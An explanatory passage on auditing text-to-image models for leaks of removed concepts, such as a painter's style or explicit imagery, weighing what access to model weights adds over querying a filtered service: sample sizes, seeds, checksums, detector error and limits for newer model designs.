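In the painter's case, the service refused 180 of 300 requests. With the weights, the auditor can run all 300 prompts without the filters and get 300 pictures. If none is in the style, the upper bound on the model's own rate is 1%, compared with 2.5% from the 120 pictures the service returned. Larger samples are also quick to produce, since Zhu could generate and check 1,500 images in a few minutes on one graphics card.

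The auditor can also fix every seed, but reproducing a leak exactly may require the same software, hardware and batch size too. Feng and Stiller's language models, for example, sometimes gave different answers when run in batches. A checksum, a short code calculated from the contents of the weights file, shows whether two audits used the same model.

The checksum can't show that the company's servers run that model. To check that, the auditor still has to compare the service's output with the local copy's. The local copy makes this easier because the auditor can generate as many reference images as needed and no longer has to trust the company to supply genuine ones.

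Access to the weights doesn't make it easier to choose the prompts. In Zhu's test, with the same weights, SLD leaked on 85.5% of images from explicit prompts and 14.1% of images from 931 less explicit prompts. An auditor can't learn from the weights which of these populations matters. Worst-case claims also remain hard to prove, because the hardness results for certification already assume full access to the model.

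Having a local copy of the model does not make detectors more accurate. Zhu corrected RECE's 1.4% leakage rate for plausible detector errors and got a rate between 0% and 0.45%. The main detector flagged 0.8–18% of images from a group of models, while a different detector flagged 29–99% of images from the same group.

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and closely related models. Zhu's theory doesn't yet cover rectified-flow models, a newer design in which the path from noise to picture involves no further randomness. Models that build pictures from image tokens have no denoising steps, so an auditor would need different methods for them.

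The weights also don't include the prompt rewriting and filters that customers encounter, so an auditor still has to send requests to the service to measure how often customers get the style.
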